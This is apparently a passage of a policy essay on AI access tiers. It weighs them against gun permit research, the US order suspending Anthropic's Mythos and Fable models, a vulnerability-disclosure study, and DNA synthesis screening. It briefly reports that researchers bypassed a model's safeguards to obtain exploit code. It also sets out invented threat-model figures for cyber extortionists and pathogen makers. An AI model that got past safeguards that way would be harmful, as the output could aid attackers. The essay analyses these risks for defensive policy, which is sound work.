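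Correcting a mistake can take a long time. At the end of 2023, the FBI still hadn't resolved 17% of that year's challenges. The House bill *H. R. 2184* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would enforce a 60-day limit for resolving requests to correct a record. Its sponsors also argue that the government should have to show a valid reason for a denial. The version in *House Report 119-338* (U.S. House of Representatives) would require the FBI to tell Congress each year how many challenges it received and how it decided them.

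A similar count would be useful for AI access, where nearly everyone a company rejects is probably honest. When a rejected security team reapplies to Anthropic, Anthropic also reviews the second application. If it published how often second applications succeeded without new evidence, outsiders could estimate how often the first review was wrong.

### Officials with discretion

Siegel suggested that permits may work partly because an official can notice something a database doesn't contain. That discretion also lets an official refuse someone for a bad reason. In 1956, after someone bombed his house in Montgomery, Alabama, Martin Luther King Jr. applied for a permit to carry a concealed gun. Local officials, who could decide who was suitable, turned him down.

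The Supreme Court has since limited this kind of discretion. In *Bruen* (2022), it struck down a New York law that required people to prove a special need for self-protection before carrying a concealed gun outside the home (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court strikes down Hawaii law regulating firearms possession*). Governments must now show that a gun law fits the country's historical tradition of gun regulation. In a footnote, the Court indicated that it wasn't questioning permit systems in which officials must issue a permit to anyone who meets fixed criteria, but it left room to challenge those systems if long waits or exorbitant fees kept ordinary people from getting a permit.

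Lawyers still disagree about how much the footnote protects. *Bruen* was about carrying a gun, but in 2024 the federal appeals court that covers Maryland relied on the footnote to uphold the state's handgun purchase licence, which a three-judge panel of the same court had earlier struck down. In May 2026, the Duke Center for Firearms Law (2026) listed a petition asking the Supreme Court whether the footnote exempts a state from justifying a training requirement on historical grounds. The Court's June 2026 decision against a Hawaii law didn't settle that question, because it concerned where permit holders may take their guns.

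The distinction between fixed criteria and discretion is useful for AI access too, even though the Second Amendment doesn't bind AI companies and nobody has a constitutional right to use Mythos. Anthropic's list of evidence for Red Team Access is fairly close to fixed criteria, although meeting it doesn't guarantee approval. OpenAI also considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity, which is more like New York's special need requirement. OpenAI could test whether its reviewers favour famous companies by having a second group judge some applications with the names and employers hidden.

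### Identity documents, delays and people without an employer

Customers have good reason to worry about handing over a passport scan and a video of their face, because they can't change their face after a leak the way they can change a password. Techzine notes that Anthropic's July 2026 consumer privacy policy doesn't specify when the company will ask for identification. The consequences of refusing are also unclear, and could range from extra safety filters to a complete block, depending on where the user lives.

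Anthropic could reduce the risk by deleting the scan and keeping only the result of the check, but that would make it harder to recognise a banned user who came back with a different document. A company that keeps face data to enforce bans should probably tell customers that it does, and for how long.

Delay is another burden on legitimate users, and how much it matters depends on what they need. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites research on flaws that attackers are already using when defenders learn of them, which stay unpatched for a median of nine days after someone detects the attack. Anthropic's target for reviewing a Red Team application is two weeks, so a company that applied on the day it discovered an attack would often get the patch before the approval. The two-day target for Defense Access, which covers responding to a break-in, suits emergencies much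 better.

Independent researchers can get access to the lower cyber tiers but usually not the higher ones, which excludes many of the people who find flaws. Mosk collected records of about 177,000 software vulnerabilities published between January 2024 and October 2026. People credited anonymously or without an employer found about 53% of them. Many of those flaws were in website plugins and small web applications, but even in the products of the large US firms discussed below, such people found about 34% before April 2026.

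Requiring applicants to belong to an organisation gives the AI company more to check. The company could instead let a bug bounty platform vouch for individuals who have reported, say, ten valid flaws through it. The platform already has records of whether their reports were valid and whether they broke its rules.

### Universities that can't use the access they win

A researcher who gets approval from an AI company may still need their employer's approval. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined the public terms of ten programmes that offered academics AI models or computing time in September 2026. Nine stated who could apply. Six didn't state how long access lasted, and seven reported no measure of whether anyone had used it.

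In eight or nine of the ten, the terms didn't make it clear that a researcher could start the intended work without further action by the university. This count includes unclear cases, which the two AI-assisted reviews of the documents often disagreed about, so it is weaker evidence than it sounds. Lavinda expected to find many hidden requirements in the application rules but found only three.

Lavinda also describes winning a workspace with 25 places for a research team. University policy required staff to consult the IT department before acquiring even a free AI tool. Lavinda asked whether the team, including supervised students, could use the workspace with public and other non-restricted information. The system created a ticket, and 18 days later nobody had sent a decision or asked for more information.

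Eighteen days isn't very long for a university, and one applicant's account can't establish how common the problem is. But the account illustrates a drawback of approving institutions, as OpenAI does for biology. The laboratory has to pass its university's review as well as the AI company's, and the company controls only its own. OpenAI requires applicants to prove that they have authority to apply, which should move some of the university's review to before the award. That avoids unused awards, but a researcher whose university never answers can't apply at all.

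Lavinda recommends that programmes record how many awards lead to actual use and how long this takes. An AI company that counted only approvals would miss the laboratories that gave up afterwards.

### When the US government blocked foreign users

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including the company's foreign employees. An official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

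The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but if it is right, the order kept very little from attackers.

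Anthropic also objected to the process, complaining in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law.

On 26 June, the Commerce Department let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, while Mythos 5 stayed restricted.

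Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so honest customers still faced some disruption after the controls ended.

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, point out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy. They argue that access to the best models is becoming part of national cyber defence, although most successful break-ins still exploit basic security failings. An ally that can't rely on access has a reason to keep an open-weight model ready.

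Nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse a model. If Anthropic had been able to apply the order exactly as written, a British hospital's security team would have lost access while an American criminal kept it.

If Anthropic had known its customers' nationalities, it could have kept serving Americans, so identity verification can protect some honest users from a broad order. Verification might also have prolonged the ban on everyone else, because fewer American customers would have had a reason to complain. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. Such controls would pass some of the work of checking nationality to employers.

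### What early access did for defenders

The best evidence of a benefit to weigh against these burdens comes from Mosk's study of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access scheme for Mythos Preview. Mosk studied IBM, which joined in May 2026, and the twelve launch partners, which include Microsoft, Google and Apple.

The main comparison is with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from using its models. Mosk also tried adding Russian firms, which are also barred, but only nine qualified. They contributed ten vulnerabilities over the whole period, so even the wider comparison is in practice with China.

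Mosk counted the vulnerabilities publicly disclosed in each firm's products each month, for six months before and after the April launch. A disclosure usually comes with a fix, so more disclosures should normally mean safer software. Mosk used difference-in-differences and measured growth proportionally because the Glasswing firms are much larger than the comparison firms.

Before the launch, each Glasswing firm had about 29 disclosures a month. That number then rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms (95% interval 46–229%), or 36 more disclosures per firm each month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose to about two and a half times their earlier level, so firms weren't just publishing trivial bugs.

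### Could something else explain the rise?

The comparison would be misleading if the Chinese government had told firms to publish less after April. Chinese rules already require firms to report flaws to a ministry within two days and restrict what they share abroad. But Chinese firms published about 62 vulnerabilities a month under their own identifiers after the launch, up from 46 before. Independent organisations, which don't need a Chinese firm's cooperation, accounted for about the same share of disclosures as before.

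The Glasswing firms are also unlikely to have simply released a backlog of old reports, because those flaws would have waited a long time for publication. The median time between reserving an identifier for a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22.

It is harder to separate Mythos Preview from the other AI tools that American firms could use. These are Mosk's estimates under different assumptions:

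| Version of the comparison | Change in disclosures |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | +120% |
| Allowing the Glasswing firms their own long-run trend | +99% |
| Using only the 27 Chinese firms Mosk identified by name | About +90% |
| Separating out the period since Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February | +63% |
| Comparing with 26 large non-Chinese firms, up to May | +40% |
| Pretending the launch happened a year earlier | −3% |

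The last row is reassuring because a fake launch shouldn't have an effect. The 63% and 40% figures suggest that the main estimate includes some benefit from models that other American firms could also buy. The 40% figure is uncertain and covers only the first two months, before the rise peaked. But the later months have a different problem, because some Glasswing partners got the newer Mythos 5 in June.

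Large increases also happened outside the original group. Oracle's disclosures rose from 28 per month before the launch to 719 per month between June and September. Anthropic didn't name the organisations it added to Glasswing in June, so Oracle may have been one of them, or it may have used something else.

The records of who found each flaw give another reason for caution. These are simple averages per Glasswing firm per month, without any adjustment for what happened in China:

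| Who found the flaw | Before access | After access | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's own staff | 3.9 | 31.9 | 32% |
| Outsiders | 17.9 | 54.0 | 42% |
| Unknown | 7.3 | 29.7 | 26% |

The largest part of the rise came from outsiders, most of whom had no access to Mythos Preview. Many of these outsiders were newcomers, who may have been using public AI tools. The eightfold increase among the firms' own staff is therefore the best evidence that Mythos Preview helped. It probably helped a lot, but "more than doubled" may overstate its effect.

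### Attackers exploited a smaller share, but not fewer flaws

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. That share then fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two-thirds, relative to Chinese firms. But the number of flaws that attackers exploited within three months didn't change relative to the 26 large non-Chinese firms. It stayed at about 6.5 a month across all the Glasswing firms, so the lower share may not mean that attackers had less success.

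The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit can fall just because more flaws are disclosed. Thirteen firms that each disclose 29 flaws a month disclose about 380 in total, and the 6.5 that attackers exploit are 1.7% of that. If early access adds 470 disclosures a month, the total rises to 850 and the same 6.5 are only 0.8% of it.

An unchanged number is still mildly good news, because publishing a flaw also tells attackers about it. Public exploit code for these firms' flaws rose by about two-thirds, and no clear increase in attacks followed. But the numbers are so small that Mosk can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a smaller increase. The fall in the share isn't robust either, since it isn't statistically significant over three months in the comparison with Chinese firms, or over one month in the comparison with the other large firms.

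The number of flaws already under attack when disclosed hadn't fallen in these data, as it eventually should if defenders were finding flaws before attackers could use them. Mosk argues that attackers had probably prepared most of those attacks before the launch, so any benefit may take longer to appear.

None of this shows that *restricting* Mythos Preview stopped attackers. Mosk compared defenders who had the model with defenders who didn't, and assumed that attackers lacked it in both cases. If Anthropic had released it to everyone, the Glasswing firms might have found just as many flaws. Attackers might have exploited more of them, or thousands of other defenders might have fixed more. The study didn't compare restricted release with general release, so it can't show which would have happened.

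### Defenders left out, and flaws left unfixed

If early access makes software safer, excluding a firm leaves its customers less safe than they could be. The Chinese products that attackers exploit are mostly routers and cameras, which attackers can infect and link into large networks. They can use those networks against people anywhere, so keeping the model from Chinese router makers may leave Americans less safe too. Anthropic would have to weigh this against the risk of giving a powerful hacking tool to firms under Chinese jurisdiction.

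Independent bug hunters had to adapt. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers and found that those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch. That is about one fewer flaw every two years for a typical researcher who specialised in that code, and the drop may partly continue an earlier decline. These researchers reported about two and a half times as many flaws in code from other non-Chinese firms, and were no more likely to stop reporting. Mosk couldn't measure whether their income fell.

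Finding flaws also helps only if somebody fixes them. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) argues that AI makes suspected flaws easy to find but leaves people to check the reports and release fixes. Suppose a model sends an open-source project 1,000 reports, of which 100 are real. If each report takes an hour to check and each real flaw takes ten hours to fix, the project's volunteers have 2,000 hours of work. Models can also help check reports and fix flaws, but someone still has to approve the changes.

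Mosk found no sign that the Glasswing firms had become slower to fix the flaws reported to them, and ruled out a slowdown of more than about 13%. That measure leaves out flaws nobody has fixed yet. Glasswing partners reportedly found over 10,000 serious flaws within a month, while the estimated rise in disclosures was only about 470 a month. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in model credits to Glasswing, but only $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. More money for the people who check and fix flaws might help defenders as much as approving more customers would.

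## How far the firearm findings carry over to cyber and biological misuse

Gun studies measure what happened when American states changed the rules for getting a common weapon. An AI company that relies on them assumes that attackers would respond to an access tier roughly as dangerous gun buyers responded to a background check or a permit. Some differences between guns and AI suggest that the gun results are too pessimistic a guide to how well access tiers would work, and others suggest that they are too optimistic.

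### Where guns and AI access differ

An AI company can cut off a customer it approved by mistake, which a gun dealer can't do. This should make access tiers more effective than gun checks, as long as the company notices the misuse before the customer gets what they need.

Americans also own hundreds of millions of guns, so a refused buyer can often find one nearby. When a company launches a more capable closed model, nobody else has a copy. The American results therefore probably understate what an access tier can do in its first few months. They become a better guide once a similar open-weight model comes out, and may then overstate the tier's effect, because nobody can withdraw the open model.

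However, shared accounts can make identity checks less effective for AI than for guns. One leaked account can serve many of the people a company has rejected, whereas a gun arms one person at a time. The share of attackers rejected is therefore a reasonable measure of a gun check, but it can badly overstate how well an access tier keeps attackers out.

Attackers also differ in skill and patience. Suppose 100 people want to use a model for cyberattacks, and 95 are unskilled and would each hit one victim, while the other five are skilled and would each hit 100. Together they would hit 595 victims. If vetting stops 60 of the unskilled attackers and none of the skilled ones, it stops 60% of attackers but prevents only about 10% of the harm. This gap is less important for guns because most shootings have few victims.

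The last difference is that gun deaths happen every day, while serious biological attacks are extremely rare. This makes a tier's effect very hard to detect, though it doesn't change how well the tier works. Each prevented attack is also worth far more, so a company can reasonably impose heavier checks in biology on weaker evidence.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Wybitul points to, may be a better comparison than guns for deciding what to restrict. It controls some of the ingredients of chemical weapons as well as the weapons themselves, which suggests that experts can sometimes break a dangerous project into parts and restrict the riskiest ones. An AI company has to do the same with knowledge, but the convention doesn't help it decide whom to trust.

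### An extortionist and a pathogen maker

The four conditions for a successful gun check also apply to an access tier, with small changes. The attacker must be unable to meet the requirements, the reviewer must notice this, the attacker's requests must trigger the check, and the attacker must have no good alternative. Multiplying the four shares gives the share of attackers whom the tier keeps from getting the help they want.

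Consider two kinds of attacker. One has few technical skills and wants to break into small companies and demand money. The other has some laboratory training, wants to make a dangerous virus, and needs help when experiments fail. All the numbers here are invented, with a central guess in brackets after each range:

| Condition | Extortionist | Pathogen maker |
|---|---|---|
| Can't meet the requirements | 80–95% (90%) | 30–90% (60%) |
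| The reviewer notices | 85–95% (90%) | 80–95% (90%) |
| Requests run into the check | 70–95% (80%) | 60–95% (80%) |
| No good alternative | 5–30% (15%) | 40–80% (60%) |
| Share stopped | 2–26% (10%) | 6–65% (26%) |

To see which condition matters most, we can move one across its range and keep the other three at their central guesses:

| Condition that varies | Extortionists stopped | Pathogen makers stopped |
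|---|---|---|
| Can't meet the requirements | 9–10% | 13–39% |
| The reviewer notices | 9–10% | 23–27% |
| Requests run into the check | 9–12% | 19–31% |
| No good alternative | 3–19% | 17–35% |

Even if the first three shares were all 100% for extortionists, the tier would stop only 15% of them, because the rest could use an open-weight model or a resold account. A company worried about extortionists would probably do more good by helping small businesses fix their software than by improving its reviews.

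In the pathogen case, the biggest uncertainty is who the attackers are. Someone who doesn't belong to an institution would almost always fail the review, while a scientist at an approved laboratory would almost always pass. The first share therefore depends mostly on what proportion of attackers are insiders, and a stricter document check wouldn't change that.

Alternatives matter nearly as much, and in biology they include biological design tools as well as chatbots. These tools are AI models that help scientists design things like proteins. Only 3% of them had safety measures in 2025, according to Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*, and eight of the 13 that one investigation rated as high-risk are open-source. They normally take expertise to use, but *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that AI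 agents can already manage the first steps, which could reduce the expertise needed.

The 26% is also a share of people denied a model's help, not a share of attacks prevented, since many of those people would have failed anyway. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), written by staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory experiments. Access to AI models didn't substantially improve their results on the full set of tasks needed to make a virus, although the group with access did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks. Those models date from mid-2025, so a trial with today's models could well have a different result.

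### Checking DNA orders

Someone who learns from a model how to build a virus still needs the genetic material. Companies that make DNA to order can compare the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and can check whether the customer is a real scientist with a reason to want it. This gives biology a second, physical checkpoint. Cyber misuse often lacks one, because someone who gets a working exploit from a model can use it without buying anything else.

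Customer checks can be inexpensive. A study that IFP cites put the cost at $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, while a typical order for gene-length DNA costs $70–210. But a supplier that checks customers can lose business to one that doesn't. *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, an article in The Scientist by an employee of a DNA company, describes the industry's voluntary scheme as useful but largely reliant on trust.

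Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026) tested the voluntary approach in *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*. With law enforcement's knowledge, they ordered fragments of the 1918 pandemic flu virus or the gene for ricin, a poison, from 38 suppliers. They used a false name and the address of an office with no laboratory. Thirty-six suppliers shipped fragments, and only one of those asked for proof of authorisation.

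This alarming result reflects the law as much as the suppliers' carelessness. US rules control genetic material that can directly produce certain dangerous viruses, as *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* explains, but they didn't cover these fragments. Several suppliers said they had recognised the sequences and shipped them because it was legal. Some said they would lose customers if they demanded authorisation.

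Legal duties seem to change this behaviour. Edison and colleagues report that after France publicised that its rules covered some longer fragments, more suppliers adopted screening tools, specifically those serving French researchers. They don't give figures, but the pattern is consistent with these firms responding to the law.

### The new US rules and their gaps

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a DNA screening policy that replaces a 2024 framework under which suppliers vouched for their own screening. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains that anyone receiving federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from approved suppliers. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

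An approved supplier must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also verify the customer, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

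The biggest gap resembles the one for private gun sales. Companies, individuals and privately funded laboratories don't have to use an approved supplier, and a supplier that sells only to them doesn't have to screen. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, proposed by Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would require the Commerce Department to write binding rules. In mid-November NTI was still urging Congress to merge the House and Senate bills and pass the result.

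The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI have signed a letter calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). This is easy for them to support because the cost would fall mainly on another industry, but leaders of US DNA companies also signed the letter.

Scientists quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese news report based on one in *Science*, welcomed the policy but listed other weaknesses. Kevin Esvelt, who worked on the test orders, worries about short fragments and orders split between suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the policy covers new DNA-making machines but not the many already in laboratories, and that people can modify pathogens without ordering a whole genome. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that NIST will get enough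 money to do its part.

The technology is also changing. Sentinel Bio has long advocated DNA screening, but Monrad and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that screening only gene-length orders is no longer enough, because there are new ways to join shorter pieces. Sentinel Bio is starting a programme on other checkpoints, such as contract laboratories and suppliers of live pathogens.

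American rules can have some effect abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to the US market. IFP found at least one example, a German supplier that began using a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US grants. But only about a quarter of the world's roughly 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA are in the US, and a third are in China.

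### How many suppliers have to screen

Partial screening can still help if attackers don't know who screens. IFP compares it with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that lets police find stolen cars. In cities that introduced LoJack, car theft fell sharply even though fewer than 2% of cars had it. Thieves couldn't tell which cars were protected, and police could follow the signal from a stolen car to whoever took it.

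The comparison is more encouraging than the arithmetic for DNA orders. Suppose an attacker picks a supplier at random, tries up to three times, and gives up if all three refuse. Suppliers that screen catch 90% of dangerous orders:

| Suppliers that screen | Attackers who fail all three times |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.07% |
| 20% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 9% |
| 80% | 37% |
| 100% | 73% |

The attacker needs to succeed only once, so screening by the first few suppliers adds almost no protection. IFP found a similar pattern using a fuller model that accounts for the attacker being caught by police or deterred. In that model, raising screening coverage from 10% to 20% brings little benefit, but the benefits rise rapidly after 50–60%. IFP recommends a target of more than 80%.

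If attackers know which suppliers don't screen, every figure in the table except the last falls to zero. IFP therefore warned against publishing lists of suppliers that screen. The new US policy includes a public list of approved suppliers, according to the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Researchers need to know where they can buy, and a supplier missing from the list might still screen, but the list makes an attacker's search easier.

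IFP also argues that counting only blocked attempts understates the value of customer checks, because the checks also deter attackers and help police find them. Wybitul similarly expects basic ID checks to be useful mainly for deterrence and later investigations. The gun evidence is a reason for caution, because federal prosecutors rarely charge anyone after a denied sale. Flagging a DNA order or an application for AI access will deter attackers only if someone investigates it.

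Still, two imperfect checkpoints can stop more people than one. If an AI tier stopped 26% of pathogen makers and DNA screening independently stopped 37%, together they would stop about 53%. The real total would probably be lower, because a scientist at a respected laboratory could pass both.

### Why counting attacks won't work

Missouri had roughly 280 gun homicides a year before it repealed its permit law, yet researchers still get quite different estimates of the repeal's effect. There have been almost no biological attacks to count, and according to IFP, nobody is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon.

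Suppose the chance of a serious AI-assisted biological attack is 2% a year without access tiers and 1% with them. The chance of ten attack-free years would be 82% without the tiers and 90% with them. A quiet decade would therefore be very weak evidence that the tiers worked. Researchers comparing attacks before and after the tiers were introduced would need more than 2,000 years of data from each period to detect the difference reliably.

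Mass shootings pose a milder version of this problem. Morral (2022), in *The Gun Laws That Work, and the Gun Laws That Don't*, notes that mass shootings declined by some definitions while a federal ban was in force. But they are so rare, and their numbers vary so much from year to year, that researchers can't reliably detect even fairly strong effects. In early 2023, RAND had found limited evidence for only one policy against mass public shootings, a ban on high-capacity magazines, according to Governing's *What Does Research Say About Gun Policies That Really Work?*. The next year, RAND found such evidence for licensing too, as The Trace (2024) reported.

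Rosanna Smart, the RAND economist who led the 2023 review, told Governing that it may be worth adopting policies with good evidence of reducing more common violence, since they may prevent some mass shootings too. The same reasoning works fairly well for cyber, because an access tier that reduces ordinary computer break-ins probably also makes an attack on a power grid a little harder. But biology has no common, minor kind of attack to learn from, and the results for cyber are a poor substitute because cyber and biological attackers have such different alternatives.

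Reason's *Gun Control* goes further and argues that violent events are too rare, and the data too imprecise, for anyone to isolate the effect of a gun law. If so, AI companies could learn nothing from these studies. The argument seems too strong for guns, since the Californian studies followed individual buyers and didn't depend on statewide death rates, but it does hold for biological attacks.

When studies are too small for ordinary significance tests, RAND's *Evaluating Methods to Estimate the Effect of State Laws on Firearm Deaths* advises policymakers to look at the range of possible effects. A company could apply this to the earlier estimate that a tier stops 6–65% of pathogen makers. If stopping 6% would justify the tier, the company can go ahead without knowing the exact figure.

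### What a company can count

A company can still measure whether the parts of its system work. The DNA test orders are a good model because they showed how suppliers treated a suspicious customer, regardless of their stated policies. *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes the Engineering Biology Research Consortium's plan for more systematic tests, in which testers will invent customer profiles and sequences and submit them as ordinary orders.

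An AI company could test its review process by having outsiders submit fake applications for each access tier without telling the reviewers. If 3 of 50 fake applicants got access, the estimated failure rate would be 6%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1–17%. Even if none did, the true rate could be as high as 7%. Some of the fake applicants should have borrowed credentials or a real employer, since a test with only easily spotted fakes would make the review look better than it is.

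The company could measure diversion by making surprise identity checks on a random sample of approved users. If 12 of 600 checks found someone other than the approved user, the company could estimate that about 2% of active accounts had been diverted. Gun researchers can't easily do this, because their trace data cover only guns that police have recovered. The company could also try to buy access from resellers and trace which accounts they use, which would help it find diverted accounts but wouldn't show how common they are.

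The time it takes to withdraw access should be measured from the first harmful request. If a customer starts misusing the model on Monday, software flags the account on Saturday and staff close it on Sunday, the customer has had nearly a week to misuse the model, even though staff acted within a day of the flag. Real cases can understate this time because they leave out misuse that nobody has found. Staged misuse avoids this problem because the testers know exactly when it began.

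Staged misuse also helps a company interpret how much misuse it finds per verified account. Suppose a company finds 8 cases per 10,000 approved accounts, and its monitoring catches 40% of the staged cases. The true number is then probably closer to 20 per 10,000, if real attackers are about as easy to spot as the testers. Without the staged cases, the company couldn't tell whether a rise from 8 to 12 meant more misuse or better detection. In biology, where a company may have few approved customers and no confirmed misuse, staged cases may be the only ones it can learn from.
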